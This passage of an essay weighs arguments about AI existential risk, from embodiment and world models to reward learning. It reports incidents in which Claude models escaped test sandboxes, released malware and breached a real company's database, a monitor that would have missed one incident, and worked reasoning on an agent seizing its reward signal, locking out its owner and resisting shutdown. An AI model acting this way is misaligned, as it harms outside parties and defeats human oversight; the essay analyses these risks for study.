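Weizenbaum's conclusion is also hard to place on a scale of risk, because he gave no probability of extinction and his argument doesn't depend on one. Others use a belief about bodies to play down the dangers of AI, but he used it to argue for a prohibition. If machines can become extremely intelligent while remaining alien to us, it is hard to see why their lack of a human body should be comforting.

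### Goals without life

Some biologists and philosophers think that a robot's body is not the kind that intelligence requires. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) begins with the fact that living things make themselves. A bacterium takes in nutrients, builds its own proteins and membrane, and would fall apart if it stopped. Its first goal is to keep existing, and nobody gave it that goal, so when it swims towards food it is acting on its own behalf.

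An algorithm gets its task, its data and its computing environment from somebody else. Jaeger thinks this is true even of language models, whose developers specify the task of finding patterns and completing text. He argues that a robot body wouldn't change this, because engineers deliberately keep software separate from hardware, whereas in an organism the two are inseparable. He concludes that algorithms will always be tools and that artificial superintelligence is an "unrealistic myth". He expects that general intelligence, if anyone ever creates it, will come from a biology laboratory.

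*Life is Precious Because it is Precarious* (2017) gives a philosophical version of the same idea, in which things matter to an organism because it can die. In *Motivations for Artificial Intelligence, for Deep Learning, for ALife* (2024), Inman Harvey, who works on artificial life, the study of lifelike processes in machines, applies the idea to the fear that robots will take over. He says AI researchers have overwhelmingly built tools that have no motivations of their own, so the risks are the fault of the human users.

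Harvey's point is about who is to blame for a disaster, which doesn't determine how likely a disaster is. If a company's AI system causes a disaster because of the goal the company gave it, the company is at fault, but the disaster has still happened. Even if Harvey is right that all robots lack motivation, that is no reason to expect fewer disasters.

The same is true of Jaeger's distinction. A system can do harm by pursuing a goal, wherever the goal came from. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the internet. It usually left a machine alone if the machine reported already having a copy, but one time in seven it installed another anyway, in case the report was false. This happened so often that the copies piled up and thousands of computers became very slow. The program had no goals of its own in Jaeger's sense,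 and Morris hadn't wanted this to happen.

Jaeger grants that algorithms can have purposes and can even choose between tasks without a person intervening. That is enough for instrumental convergence. Omohundro's chess robot doesn't need a bacterium's urge to survive. It has a reason to avoid being switched off even though someone else gave it the goal of playing chess.

Jaeger has a better argument for low risk. He lists seven features of general intelligence and thinks that algorithms can handle only three: reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. The others are common sense, setting and adjusting goals, coping with ambiguity, and finding new ways to represent what one knows. Organisms live in what he calls a large world, where most problems are badly defined, while an algorithm operates in a small world, where somebody has defined everything in advance. If he is right, a machine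 that tried to outmanoeuvre humanity would soon meet a situation it couldn't make sense of.

This is an empirical claim, and if true, it would set a real limit on the danger. The humanoid results are weak evidence against it, because the models coped with rooms they hadn't seen before. But the tasks had exact rules for success. To pass the coffee test, a model had to get at least 150 ml of water through the dripper and spill no more than 5%. Jaeger could fairly call that a small world. He also accepts that algorithms may outdo people at specific tasks. It isn't clear how many tasks, such as writing malware or running a company's logistics, a system would have to master before its lack of general intelligence stopped being reassuring.

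Other people who connect agency with life are less sure that machines will continue to lack agency and therefore be safe. *On the possibility of deep alignment* (2025) argues that sophisticated agency needs "mortal" computation, in which what a system has learned can't outlive its hardware. Ordinary computers are "immortal" because anyone can easily make a perfect copy of what a system has learned and run it on another machine. This copying also lets AI developers scale up quickly. The paper describes it as good news that a system can't easily combine rapid scaling with real agency, but says that an AI with real motivations would raise concerns about its self-interest.

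In *Modelling the Threat from AI*, Ali Hossaini, an engineering researcher at King's College London, draws nearly the same contrast as Jaeger between organisms that maintain themselves and machines that pursue goals set from outside. He thinks the most plausible threat from AI is that biological-style agency will emerge in digital systems, whether or not they are especially intelligent. Jaeger and Hossaini could agree that a bacterium has this kind of agency and a chatbot lacks it. But they disagree about whether software could acquire it, so Jaeger dismisses the danger that Hossaini considers the most urgent.

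### Hawkins and the old brain

Jeff Hawkins, who invented the PalmPilot and later founded a brain-research company, makes a similar argument about motivation in his 2021 book *A Thousand Brains*, but he doesn't say that goals require life. He thinks the neocortex, the wrinkled outer layer of the human brain, consists of about 150,000 small columns that all learn in the same way. A column learns what a coffee cup is by tracking where a fingertip is on the cup as the finger moves. He concludes that intelligence requires movement and sensation, but he allows for unusual bodies, including virtual ones, so a machine might learn by moving around the internet.

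Hawkins's reassurance comes from another part of the theory, in which hunger, fear and aggression arise in older parts of the brain and the neocortex only supplies a model of the world. He compares this model to a map. A general can use a map to surround an army and a trader can use the same map to sell cloth, but the map itself has no goals. If engineers copied the neocortex and left out the old brain's drives, they would have an intelligent machine with no wish to survive or dominate. He also doubts that such a machine could suddenly become superintelligent, because it would have to learn new things by trying them out in the world, which takes time.

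The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes reviewed the book on the forum LessWrong that year. He accepted much of Hawkins's division of the brain but rejected his conclusion. Byrnes argued that developers will have to add something that does the old brain's job, because nobody will spend billions of dollars on a machine that knows everything and does nothing. Hawkins agrees that an intelligent machine will need goals and that people will have to design them. Byrnes thinks the problem starts there, because nobody knows how to design a motivational system that reliably produces the goals we want, and a machine with almost any ambitious goal has reason to protect itself.

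Leaving out the old brain removes jealousy and rage, but it doesn't remove every reason to resist being shut down. Robots that care only about building a settlement on Mars, for example, would have a reason to ignore a shutdown order even if nobody had given them a fear of death.

Byrnes's reply defeats the claim that intelligence without human drives is automatically safe, but Hawkins could still be right that developers will choose good goals. Oddly, Hawkins and Bostrom largely agree about the nature of intelligence, since both think it comes without any particular goals. Hawkins infers that machines won't want to harm us unless we make them want to, while Bostrom infers that nothing about their intelligence will stop them from harming us. Mitchell is also sceptical of the standard risk scenarios, but for the opposite reason, that intelligence and drives probably can't be separated.

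### Roboticists who expected machines to win

People hold many versions of this belief, so it isn't surprising that Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlation between choosing "embodied systems" and forecasts about AI. Even people who spent their careers building robots have reached opposite conclusions.

Kevin Warwick, then a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was one of the most alarmed. His 1997 book *March of the Machines* opens by describing a 2050 in which machines rule and keep people for the work they are still useful for. He argued that humans dominate the Earth because they are the most intelligent things on it, that machines could become more intelligent than humans fairly soon, and that machines will therefore probably dominate. His laboratory had built small wheeled robots that learned by trial and error to avoid obstacles, and he thought they showed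 where the technology was heading.

Warwick was writing about robots in particular, and he didn't set out to prove that every possible mind needs a body. But in a later introductory book on AI he defined intelligence as the information processing that lets a being pursue its own survival. That is close to what Jaeger thinks, except that Warwick was happy to apply it to machines. A believer in this definition who expects intelligent machines should expect machines that try to survive, which helps to explain the alarm. (The weak point is the step from intelligence to dominance. The most intelligent person in a country doesn't usually run it.)

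In 1979, Hans Moravec's Stanford Cart, a wheeled robot with a camera, took about five hours to cross a room full of chairs. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that it was comparatively easy to make computers match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, and very hard to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. His explanation was much like Brooks's: evolution had been improving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, whereas abstract thought was recent. He thought robots that had to get around in the world were the surest route to intelligent machines, and he welcomed the prospect that these machines would be humanity's heirs.

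Moravec thought a body helped intelligence develop but was not an essential part of it. *Mind Children* describes a robot surgeon that copies a person's brain into a computer, layer by layer, until the mind is running on the machine and the old body can die. He later added that a mind in a computer would need a body or a convincing simulation of one, because people in sensory-deprivation tanks soon begin to hallucinate.

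Moravec and Brooks agreed about evolution and about the difficulty of movement, but they made very different forecasts. Moravec thought that robots mainly lacked computing power. He compared the human retina with robot vision programs and estimated that a brain does the equivalent of about ten trillion calculations a second. He expected a $1,000 computer to match that by 2030. Brooks thinks that the field also lacks ideas, good hands and experience of real homes, and progress on those doesn't follow a predictable schedule. Moravec expected robots with human intelligence to be common by 2038, while Brooks doesn't expect a robot to match a dog before 2048.

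## Doubt that language models lead to general intelligence

Brooks thinks robotics still lacks both ideas and good hands. Many researchers with no interest in robots think language models also lack something that general intelligence requires, and that more data and bigger computers won't supply it. They disagree about what is missing. Candidates include a world model, explicit logical symbols, lasting memory and, for Sutton, learning from the results of one's own actions.

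People often get from this doubt to a relaxed view of AI risk as follows:

1. General intelligence needs something that language models lack.
2. So general intelligence is far off.
3. So existential risk is not a present concern.

Even if language models lack something essential, general intelligence could arrive soon, because another research group might be about to supply what is missing. And even if general intelligence is far off, AI risk could still be urgent, because a system without it might do enormous damage or because the problem might take so long to solve that people need to start now.

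Doubt also comes in degrees, so a researcher who doubts that language models will lead to general intelligence can still see a serious risk in them. Suppose a researcher gives language models only a 15% chance of leading to general intelligence in the next twenty years, and thinks general intelligence would bring a 10% chance of existential catastrophe. That route alone then carries a 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5% risk of existential catastrophe, or about 1 in 67.

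### LeCun's world models

Yann LeCun is the best-known person who both doubts that language models lead to general intelligence and is relaxed about AI risk. He won the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for work on deep learning. He is the only one of the three who isn't deeply concerned about the risks of AI, according to *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026). He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs AMI Labs, a company that builds world models. It raised $1.03 billion when it was less than three months old, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

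Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) describes an April 2026 lecture in which LeCun explained how a system could use a world model to plan. The system would consider many sequences of actions, predict the outcome of each, and choose one that reaches its goal. A person does this when they move a glass away from the edge of a table before reaching for the salt.

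AMI Labs trains its models to predict an abstract summary of what a camera or other sensor picks up, leaving out details that nobody could predict. Similarly, a driver needs to predict whether the car in front will brake, but not how each leaf on the roadside trees will move.

The approach has had some success. In 2025 LeCun's colleagues at Meta trained a model called V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video, and then on about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. The model could control a robot arm by predicting the results of possible movements, and the arm could pick up and move unfamiliar objects in laboratories that were not in the training data. Meta reported success rates of 65% to 80%. This is far from general intelligence, but it shows that planning with a learned world model can work on a real robot.

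### His case against language models

LeCun told an audience at Brown that current systems fool people into thinking they are smart because they manipulate language, but that these systems are helpless in the physical world. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he was still calling them a dead end in July 2026.

One of his arguments is about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun estimates that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second, so the child has taken in

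16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 10¹⁴ bytes

through the eyes alone. That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large language model, which would take a person hundreds of thousands of years to read. He concludes that text is too thin a source for human-level intelligence.

Bytes are a poor measure of how much there is to learn. A child receives seven billion of them in an hour of staring at a wall. Children born blind take in far less data and still grow up intelligent, though unlike a model trained only on text, they can touch, hear and act on things. LeCun replies that repetition in visual data is useful, because a learner can find patterns only in data that is partly predictable. That's a good reason to train on video, but it doesn't show that video is necessary.

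Another argument, from his talks in 2023, is about errors. A language model produces an answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course for good, then the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is almost never right.

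The formula assumes that the model never corrects an error. If it corrects 99% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to one in 100,000 tokens, and the 1,000-token answer is right 99% of the time. The argument therefore depends on whether language models can detect their own mistakes, and they have become much better at that since 2023.

LeCun also said that language models can't think for a long time about a hard problem, according to *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of one of his talks. This criticism no longer holds. In some of the 2026 security tests that went wrong, described below, Claude models worked on one problem for between 10 and 34 hours, although they didn't always reason well.

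### How far away is far away?

LeCun is unworried about extinction for two separate reasons. He thinks machines with human-level intelligence are still a while away, and that when people do build them, they can build them to be safe.

Of LeCun's reasons for doubting AI risk, only his claim that human-level AI is far off depends on his criticism of language models. In October 2026 he told an audience in Seoul that AI taking over the world is science fiction and that current AI isn't smart enough to control humanity (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). At Brown he said that in five years we might, at best, be convinced we were on a good path to human-level intelligence.

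These forecasts still put general intelligence fairly near. In the talk that Digital Watch summarises, LeCun was optimistic that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, using designs other than language models. While still at Meta, he told a World Economic Forum panel that he expected a new kind of AI to emerge within three to five years. LeCun likes to compare making AI safe with making airliners safe. A new airliner takes roughly five to ten years to develop, so if making human-level AI safe is about as hard, engineers should already be working on it.

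LeCun's own company, AMI Labs, is also trying to bring general intelligence closer. It wants to use its systems in factories, robots and healthcare, so they would be able to do things in the physical world that LeCun says today's language models can't. If the company succeeds in building what language models lack, the distance to general intelligence would no longer be a reason to think the risk is low, and the case for low risk would depend on whether the systems were safe.

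### Objectives that a machine cannot break

Developers currently make language models safer by training them further, which makes harmful answers less likely but not impossible. LeCun wants systems that are safe "by design", as he said in a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. He told Time in *Yann LeCun* that developers could hard-wire objectives into a system so that it cannot produce an output that violates its guardrails.

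In simplified form, the machine would choose its actions a₁, a₂, … by solving this problem:

minimise Σ C(sₜ), subject to G(sₜ) ≤ 0 at every step, where sₜ₊₁ = F(sₜ, aₜ)

F is the world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. C measures how far the task is from being finished. G is the guardrail, which is positive in any state that breaks the rules. A kitchen robot might have a guardrail against moving a knife quickly near a person. It would then reject any plan it predicted would break that rule, even if the plan would chop the onions faster.

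This is an advantage over hoping that training has covered every case. The machine's safety doesn't depend on its motives, since it can't select a plan that it predicts will break the rule.

The guardrail applies to the states that the world model predicts, so a harmful plan can pass if the model gets the consequences wrong. Good planning can make this worse. Suppose the robot considers a million plans, of which 100,000 would hurt someone, and its world model misses the harm in only one harmful plan in 10,000. Ten harmful plans then pass, along with about 900,000 safe ones. If the robot picked at random, it would choose a harmful plan about once in 90,000 tries. But it picks the plan that scores best on the task, and the ten harmful plans could score highest because they cut corners.

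Somebody also has to write G. A safe speed for a knife is fairly easy to specify, but "don't manipulate people" is much harder to express in terms of a machine's learned summary of the world. On Facebook in 2019, Stuart Russell put to LeCun a version of Omohundro's chess-robot argument in which the robot fetches coffee. LeCun replied that the robot would have no reason to resist shutdown once the coffee arrived, and that only a very foolish designer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards.

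They seem to agree about more than they admit. Both think a machine's behaviour depends on the objective people give it. LeCun also says that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for dominance, and a commenter on *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post about his proposal, endorses that view. Like Hawkins and Byrnes, they disagree about how hard it is to get the objective and safeguards right, and a theory of world models doesn't settle that.

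LeCun's support for open-source AI creates another difficulty, because anyone who can download and modify the system can delete the guardrail and keep the planner. He has answered that well-funded, well-intentioned people will have better AI than criminals and will use it to stop them. That may be true, but the system's safety would then depend on those people succeeding, so it would no longer be safe by construction.

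LeCun's comparison with aircraft supports his argument less than he seems to think. When he used it in his interview, Time added an editor's note that thousands of passengers had died in the trial and error behind modern aviation safety. Engineers could learn from each crash because everyone else was still alive. He answers that AI will also improve gradually, in one field after another, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and take over. Gradual progress would help by giving people warnings, though they would still have to act on them.

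LeCun admits that nobody has a good design for a superintelligent system yet, so his confidence that one would be safe depends on engineering work that has barely begun. He could be right, since engineers have solved many problems that once looked impossible. But a person could accept everything he believes about intelligence and still put the chance of failure at 10%.

### Doubters who worry

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has criticised language models for at least as long as LeCun has, and has argued for years that making them larger won't lead to general intelligence. He thinks they lack reliable world models and that AI needs to combine neural networks with explicit symbols, the kind of representation that lets a calculator add any two numbers, including ones unlike any it has added before.

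Yet in 2023 Marcus signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and told a US Senate committee that the government should set up an agency to oversee AI. In an essay that year, "AI risk ≠ AGI risk", he said that he was more worried in the near term about mediocre AI than about superintelligence. He argued that a system needs to be widely available, but not brilliant, to help terrorists or fill the internet with lies, and that unreliability is part of what makes a system dangerous when it has access to important infrastructure.

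Marcus thinks extinction is unlikely and has put the chance at a low single-digit percentage, which places him closer to LeCun than to those who expect it. But he argues that AI is dangerous because of the same flaw that LeCun cites to dismiss the danger. LeCun sometimes treats the flaw as a danger too. He said at Brown that almost none of the AI agents now in fashion can predict the results of their actions, and that this "might be dangerous".

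Russell is a clearer example of why doubts about language models are not enough to make people relaxed about existential risk. He has long warned that AI could escape human control, and he thinks the industry has put too much faith in scale. TechSpot quotes him criticising the "vast investments in scaling".

Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is a science-fiction term and that the current alarm is very harmful. He treats AI as an economic and social phenomenon, which gives him a reason to dislike talk of a single machine mind, whether or not language models have a world model.

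### The AAAI survey

The best evidence for a larger group comes from a report on the future of the field by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). A panel of 24 researchers, including both Brooks and Russell, prepared it between summer 2024 and spring 2025, and 475 people answered an accompanying survey. Two-thirds of the respondents worked mainly in universities, and about a fifth were students.

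The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question covered all current approaches, not just language models. It was also limited to scaling, so someone who expected language models to reach AGI with a few new ideas added could still have answered "unlikely". Many respondents seem to have thought symbolic techniques were needed. In the AAAI results on reasoning, 62% estimated that these techniques would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning.

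Despite these doubts, many respondents cared about AI safety. Among those who answered the questions on ethics and safety, 72% chose technical research as a way to address AI safety and 61% chose regulation. Two-thirds said the subject was relevant or very relevant to their own work. However, respondents could choose which topics to answer questions about, and those who cared about safety were presumably more likely to pick this one. Only about a third of the sample seems to have answered, since almost all the percentages in this part of the survey correspond to whole numbers of people out of 160 (71.88% is 115 people, for instance).

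The questions about AGI give a better idea of how doubt and caution go together. According to The Decoder, 82% thought that if private companies develop AGI, it should be under public control. If the same people answered both questions, at least

76% + 82% − 100% = 58%

doubted scaling and also wanted public control. O'Donovan and colleagues quote another result, that 77% would put designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly.

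Most respondents doubted the method and wanted more control over the result, but 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms exist. None of these answers measures fear of extinction. A person might want AGI under public control because they fear a monopoly, or choose safety research because chatbots give bad medical advice. Misinformation was the most common ethical concern, chosen by 75% of those who answered. The published results show that doubt and caution often occur in the same person, but they don't compare doubters with believers, so we can't tell whether doubters were less cautious than everyone else.

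### What the proofs of 2026 change

The respondents were judging the AI of 2024 and early 2025. According to 박, LeCun said in October 2026 that current AI reproduces knowledge humans have already accumulated, except in mathematics and software development.

That is a big exception. Later the same month, OpenAI and Anthropic each released an AI refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption in computer science. It concerns puzzles in which the solver must determine whether some combination of true and false values can satisfy a long list of conditions. The hypothesis was that the time needed to solve the hardest of these must grow exponentially with the number of unknowns. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in "The Exponential Time Refutation" that OpenAI's refutation came with a computer-checked proof. An internal version of Claude, which is built on a language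 model, found the main algorithm in Anthropic's refutation without human help.

The model could not have copied this result from its training data, because nobody had found it before. The result also counts against the argument about errors. If each token had even a one-in-10,000 chance of permanently ruining the proof, a model that wrote 100,000 tokens to reach the answer would succeed about once in 22,000 attempts. Evidently models can recover from their mistakes, at least in mathematics.

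LeCun can reasonably reply that mathematics is unusually well suited to a system without a model of the physical world, because its rules are exact and a program can check the result. Kitchen work has no such rules or checks, and language models that control robots still struggle to load a dishwasher. The proofs show that a system can do some of the hardest intellectual work before it can handle the physical world as well as a toddler does, but they don't show that general intelligence is possible without a world model.

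It matters for risk that language models became good at mathematics and programming first, because computer security and AI research are largely software work. A system that was excellent at these and poor at everything else could still help people find what language models lack. So even if they do lack something, that is weaker evidence that general intelligence is far off than it would be if their early strengths had been, say, poetry and chess.

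### Harm without the missing ingredient

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to find information hidden in a fictional company's computers. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, and it got into a real security company's database.

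LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about recent incidents of this kind, which also included OpenAI agents breaking into the AI company Hugging Face. He said the agents did what people had asked them to do, and he blamed the badly designed sandboxes that should have contained them. He called the incidents totally preventable.

LeCun is right about the sandboxes. Anthropic also believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if it had isolated the tests from the internet as it intended. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, much as he does, but after a longer investigation it concluded that the models' behaviour was also misaligned. "They did what they were asked" isn't very reassuring, because the standard worry about alignment is that a machine will do exactly what somebody asked.

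LeCun's theory suggests that the incidents happened because the models couldn't predict what their actions would do. The evidence only partly fits this explanation. One model wrongly concluded that it was working in a copy of the entire internet, and stopped when it realised its mistake. Mythos 5's behaviour is harder to explain this way. It kept writing that it was in a simulation, but when investigators showed the same evidence to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time and without the earlier context, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When the investigators reran parts of the incident with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model became more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

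A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise and attacked it.

So better predictions might have prevented some of the harm, but in the worst case the model could apparently predict correctly, and its reasoning was biased towards finishing the task. This is also a problem for built-in guardrails, because a rule against harming real systems works only if the machine classifies the system it is acting on as real. Anthropic found that one of its monitors, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning would have led it to classify everything as simulated.

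Later models still behaved badly, but less often. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 were willing to do so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is unsure how far these figures apply outside a simulation.

The incidents were also much smaller than the disasters feared by people who worry about extinction. Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, worked together or tried to hide what they had done. Breaking into a database is a step towards ruling the world only if the intruder wants that and can manage the other steps, which may well require the common sense and physical understanding that LeCun says are missing. A sceptic can therefore accept everything in the assessment and still think existential risk is remote, but can't argue that a machine needs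 a humanlike world model to get out of a test and do damage.

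## The belief that intelligence is learning from experience and reward

Richard Sutton agrees with LeCun that language models won't lead to general intelligence, but his objection is that they get no feedback in training on whether they have succeeded. A person who forecasts rain can check the next day whether it rained, while a language model trained on written forecasts is corrected only against what some forecaster wrote. Sutton told Patel that without a goal there is no right thing to say, and that without a truth to check against, nothing the model has absorbed counts as knowledge.

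Patel replied that a language model will predict what a user will say next if you ask it to. Sutton answered that the model won't be surprised if the user says something else. Nothing in the model changes, whereas a learner in his sense would adjust and predict better next time.

Sutton's design for an agent has four parts, and a squirrel trying to reach a bird feeder would need all of them. It would use perception to work out where it is, a transition model to predict what will happen if it jumps from this branch, a value function to estimate how much reward to expect from here on, and a policy to pick its next move.

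The value function helps an agent learn when rewards are rare. A chess player gets no reward until the game ends, but capturing a bishop raises the player's estimated chance of winning, and that rise can reinforce the move that caused it. Sutton developed this method, temporal-difference learning, in the 1980s. He thinks the same process could guide someone who spends ten years building a company before getting paid.

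Sutton also told Patel that anyone who understood a squirrel would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel objected that nobody in the Arctic could work out alone how to hunt a seal and prepare it safely, so people must learn by copying their elders. Sutton accepted this but called copying a small addition to trial and error. It is surprising to treat a squirrel's abilities as most of human intelligence now that AI systems can prove important theorems. But nobody has built a machine as agile as a squirrel, and Sutton could say that he would expect both results if language and mathematics were the easy part.

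### Oak Lab and learning that never stops

By 2026 Sutton had founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. He still estimated that language made up about a quarter of intelligence. His main complaint to Sequoia Capital was that a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, never change while people use it. He and Javed think the world is so much bigger than any mind that no training in advance can cover it. For example, a new employee has to find out what a particular client likes.

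The obstacle is that learning from one new example often damages what a neural network has already learned. Sutton thinks this can be fixed. He would give every weight its own learning speed, so that most barely change, and keep adding new random units to try out. He and Javed are aiming for a mind with a trillion weights that runs on 20 watts, about as much as a human brain uses. Despite their low opinion of language models, they don't expect a long wait. Javed thinks such a mind could be possible in five to ten years.

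Sutton's criticism fits the first stage of a language model's training better than the later ones. When Patel pointed out that a model had won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, Sutton agreed that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof. Developers now also use reinforcement learning to train language models in programming and computer use. By Sutton's standard, these models are at least partly goal-seeking, so his argument is a poor reason to assume that they can't be dangerous agents.

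An agent that never stops learning would also be harder to test for safety than a model with fixed weights, because it could pass every test and then learn something harmful. Sutton sees a related danger for the AIs themselves. He told Patel that a digital mind could take in viruses or hidden goals when it absorbs what its copies have learned, and that this will become a big concern.

### What a reward learner maximises

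The usual objective for a reinforcement learner is the expected sum of discounted rewards:

E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …] = E[Σ γᵗRₜ₊₁], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here t is the time step, and Rₜ₊₁ is the reward that arrives after the action at step t. The discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. E is the expected value, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The agent looks for the policy that maximizes this expression.

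The discount factor, γ, determines how patient the agent is. One point a day forever is worth 1/(1 − γ) points, which is 2 if γ is 0.5 and 100 if γ is 0.99.

The formula doesn't specify what R should measure. "The reward function is arbitrary," Sutton told Patel. The reward might be winning for a chess program or something to do with nuts for a squirrel. Sutton would like part of the reward to come from understanding the environment better, but an agent could be intelligent in his sense without such a reward.

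Some reinforcement learning researchers doubt that a reward can represent every goal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists the belief that it can as one of the field's dogmas. Because a reward is a single number, it requires an exchange rate between everything a person cares about. A mother might refuse to say how many of her son's birthday parties are worth one broken arm for her daughter, but a reward function covering both would have to imply an answer. If one number can't represent some human goals, a system that learns from reward will pursue a distorted version of them, however careful its designers are.

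### The argument that it would seize the signal

Hutter used this kind of objective to argue for danger in his 2022 paper with Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne. The problem they illustrate with a box and a camera would also arise for an agent that runs a greenhouse. Every evening a camera photographs the tomatoes, a program uses the photograph to score their health from 0 to 1, and the agent receives the score as its reward. The owner wants healthy tomatoes, but the agent's past rewards fit the hypothesis that reward depends on the tomatoes and the hypothesis that it depends on the photograph equally well. Cohen and colleagues describe this as being unable to separate the message from the thing it refers to.

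Their argument rests on six assumptions, which would apply to the greenhouse as follows.

1. An advanced agent is at least as good as a person at thinking up hypotheses about its environment. It will therefore think of both the tomatoes and the photograph.
2. It understands what learning costs and what it is worth, and acts on that. It will run an experiment if the answer is worth the trouble.
3. It has no strong built-in bias towards the goal its designers had in mind.
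4. Finding out which hypothesis is right is cheap. The agent can hold a picture of perfect tomatoes in front of the camera for one evening.
5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, it is probably possible for an agent with enough kinds of action available. Permanently securing the camera is such an achievement.
6. An advanced agent will probably beat a less capable one in any contest that it is possible to win. Here the less capable side is the people who want the camera back.

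A made-up calculation shows why the agent would bother with the experiment. Suppose honest gardening earns 0.8 points a day and γ is 0.99, so carrying on as usual is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 points. The experiment takes a whole day, during which the agent does no gardening. If reward follows the tomatoes, it earns nothing that day and then goes back to work, for a total of 0.99 × 80 = 79.2. If reward follows the photograph, it earns 1 point that day and every day afterwards, for a total of 100. Let p be the probability it gives to the photograph. The experiment is worthwhile if

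79.2(1 − p) + 100p > 80

which is true whenever p is above about 4%. An agent with γ = 0.5 would need p to be above 67%. This is why one proposed remedy is to build agents that care only about the near future.

Suppose the agent has learned that the photograph earns the points, but each day there is a 1% chance that the owner finds the picture and shuts the agent down for good. Cheating is now worth only 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99), or about 50 points, so the agent does better by growing tomatoes. Cheating is the better choice only if the daily chance of getting caught is below about 0.25%. A weak agent therefore has a selfish reason to behave, while an agent that could lock the owner out has a reason to do so. The two might look equally well behaved in tests.

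The assumption about bias is doubtful for an agent that starts as a language model, because its training text already includes a great deal about what people want from a greenhouse. The assumption about what is possible is very broad, because an event that no theory rules out, such as one burglar robbing every bank in London in a night, can still be unlikely. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that this assumption fails for an AI restricted to simple actions, though internet access could allow many complicated ones.

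In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen (2022) put the probability of an existential catastrophe above 35%, based on his credences in these six assumptions and in different possible futures. If the assumptions were independent and equally likely, each would have to be about 84% likely for all six to have a 35% chance of holding. At 70% each, that chance would be only 12%.

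The assumptions don't include the belief that intelligence is learning from reward. Someone who thinks intelligence is something else entirely could still worry about what a capable reward learner would do if somebody built one. Sutton's theory makes him optimistic, but it can also strengthen the case for alarm. It implies that every truly intelligent machine will be a reward learner, which is a reason to expect that somebody will build one.

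Designers may be able to avoid the problem. Cohen and colleagues discuss agents that avoid risks, agents that infer what people want from their behaviour, and "quantilisers", which pick at random from the better actions a person might take and so rarely do anything extreme. Cohen and colleagues have concerns about all of these designs. In an article by the University of Oxford, Cohen asked whether laws could keep people from ever deploying such agents. In 2024 he, Bengio, Russell and two colleagues argued in *Science* that governments should ban developers from building sufficiently capable agents that plan far ahead.

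*Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, proposes a remedy: an agent that judges every plan by its current reward function, even a plan to change that function. A greenhouse agent of this kind would gain nothing by rewriting its scoring program to award a million points, because the current program gives no points for that. It could still gain points by giving the camera a false view, since the current program scores photographs. It would also have a reason to stop people from correcting the function later, unless its designers made it ignore future changes to the function when it plans.

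### Rewards that users can adjust

David Silver, a former student of Sutton's, led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), he and Sutton expect agents to gain superhuman abilities by learning mostly from the results of their own actions. For example, an expert grading cake recipes can only reward those that look good to them, but an agent that learns whether people enjoyed eating the cake could discover better ones. Silver and Sutton hope to fix bad rewards by changing them as the agent learns.

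Many numbers could serve as rewards, such as exam results, sales and carbon dioxide levels, but none covers everything a user might want. So Silver and Sutton suggest a neural network that calculates the reward from many signals, depending on what the user asks for. For someone who wants to get fitter, the reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps, and for someone who wants to learn Spanish, on exam results. Users would also report how satisfied they are, and the system would use their answers to correct the reward. Under this proposal, if an agent were making far too many paperclips, signs of human concern would change its reward before it used up the Earth.

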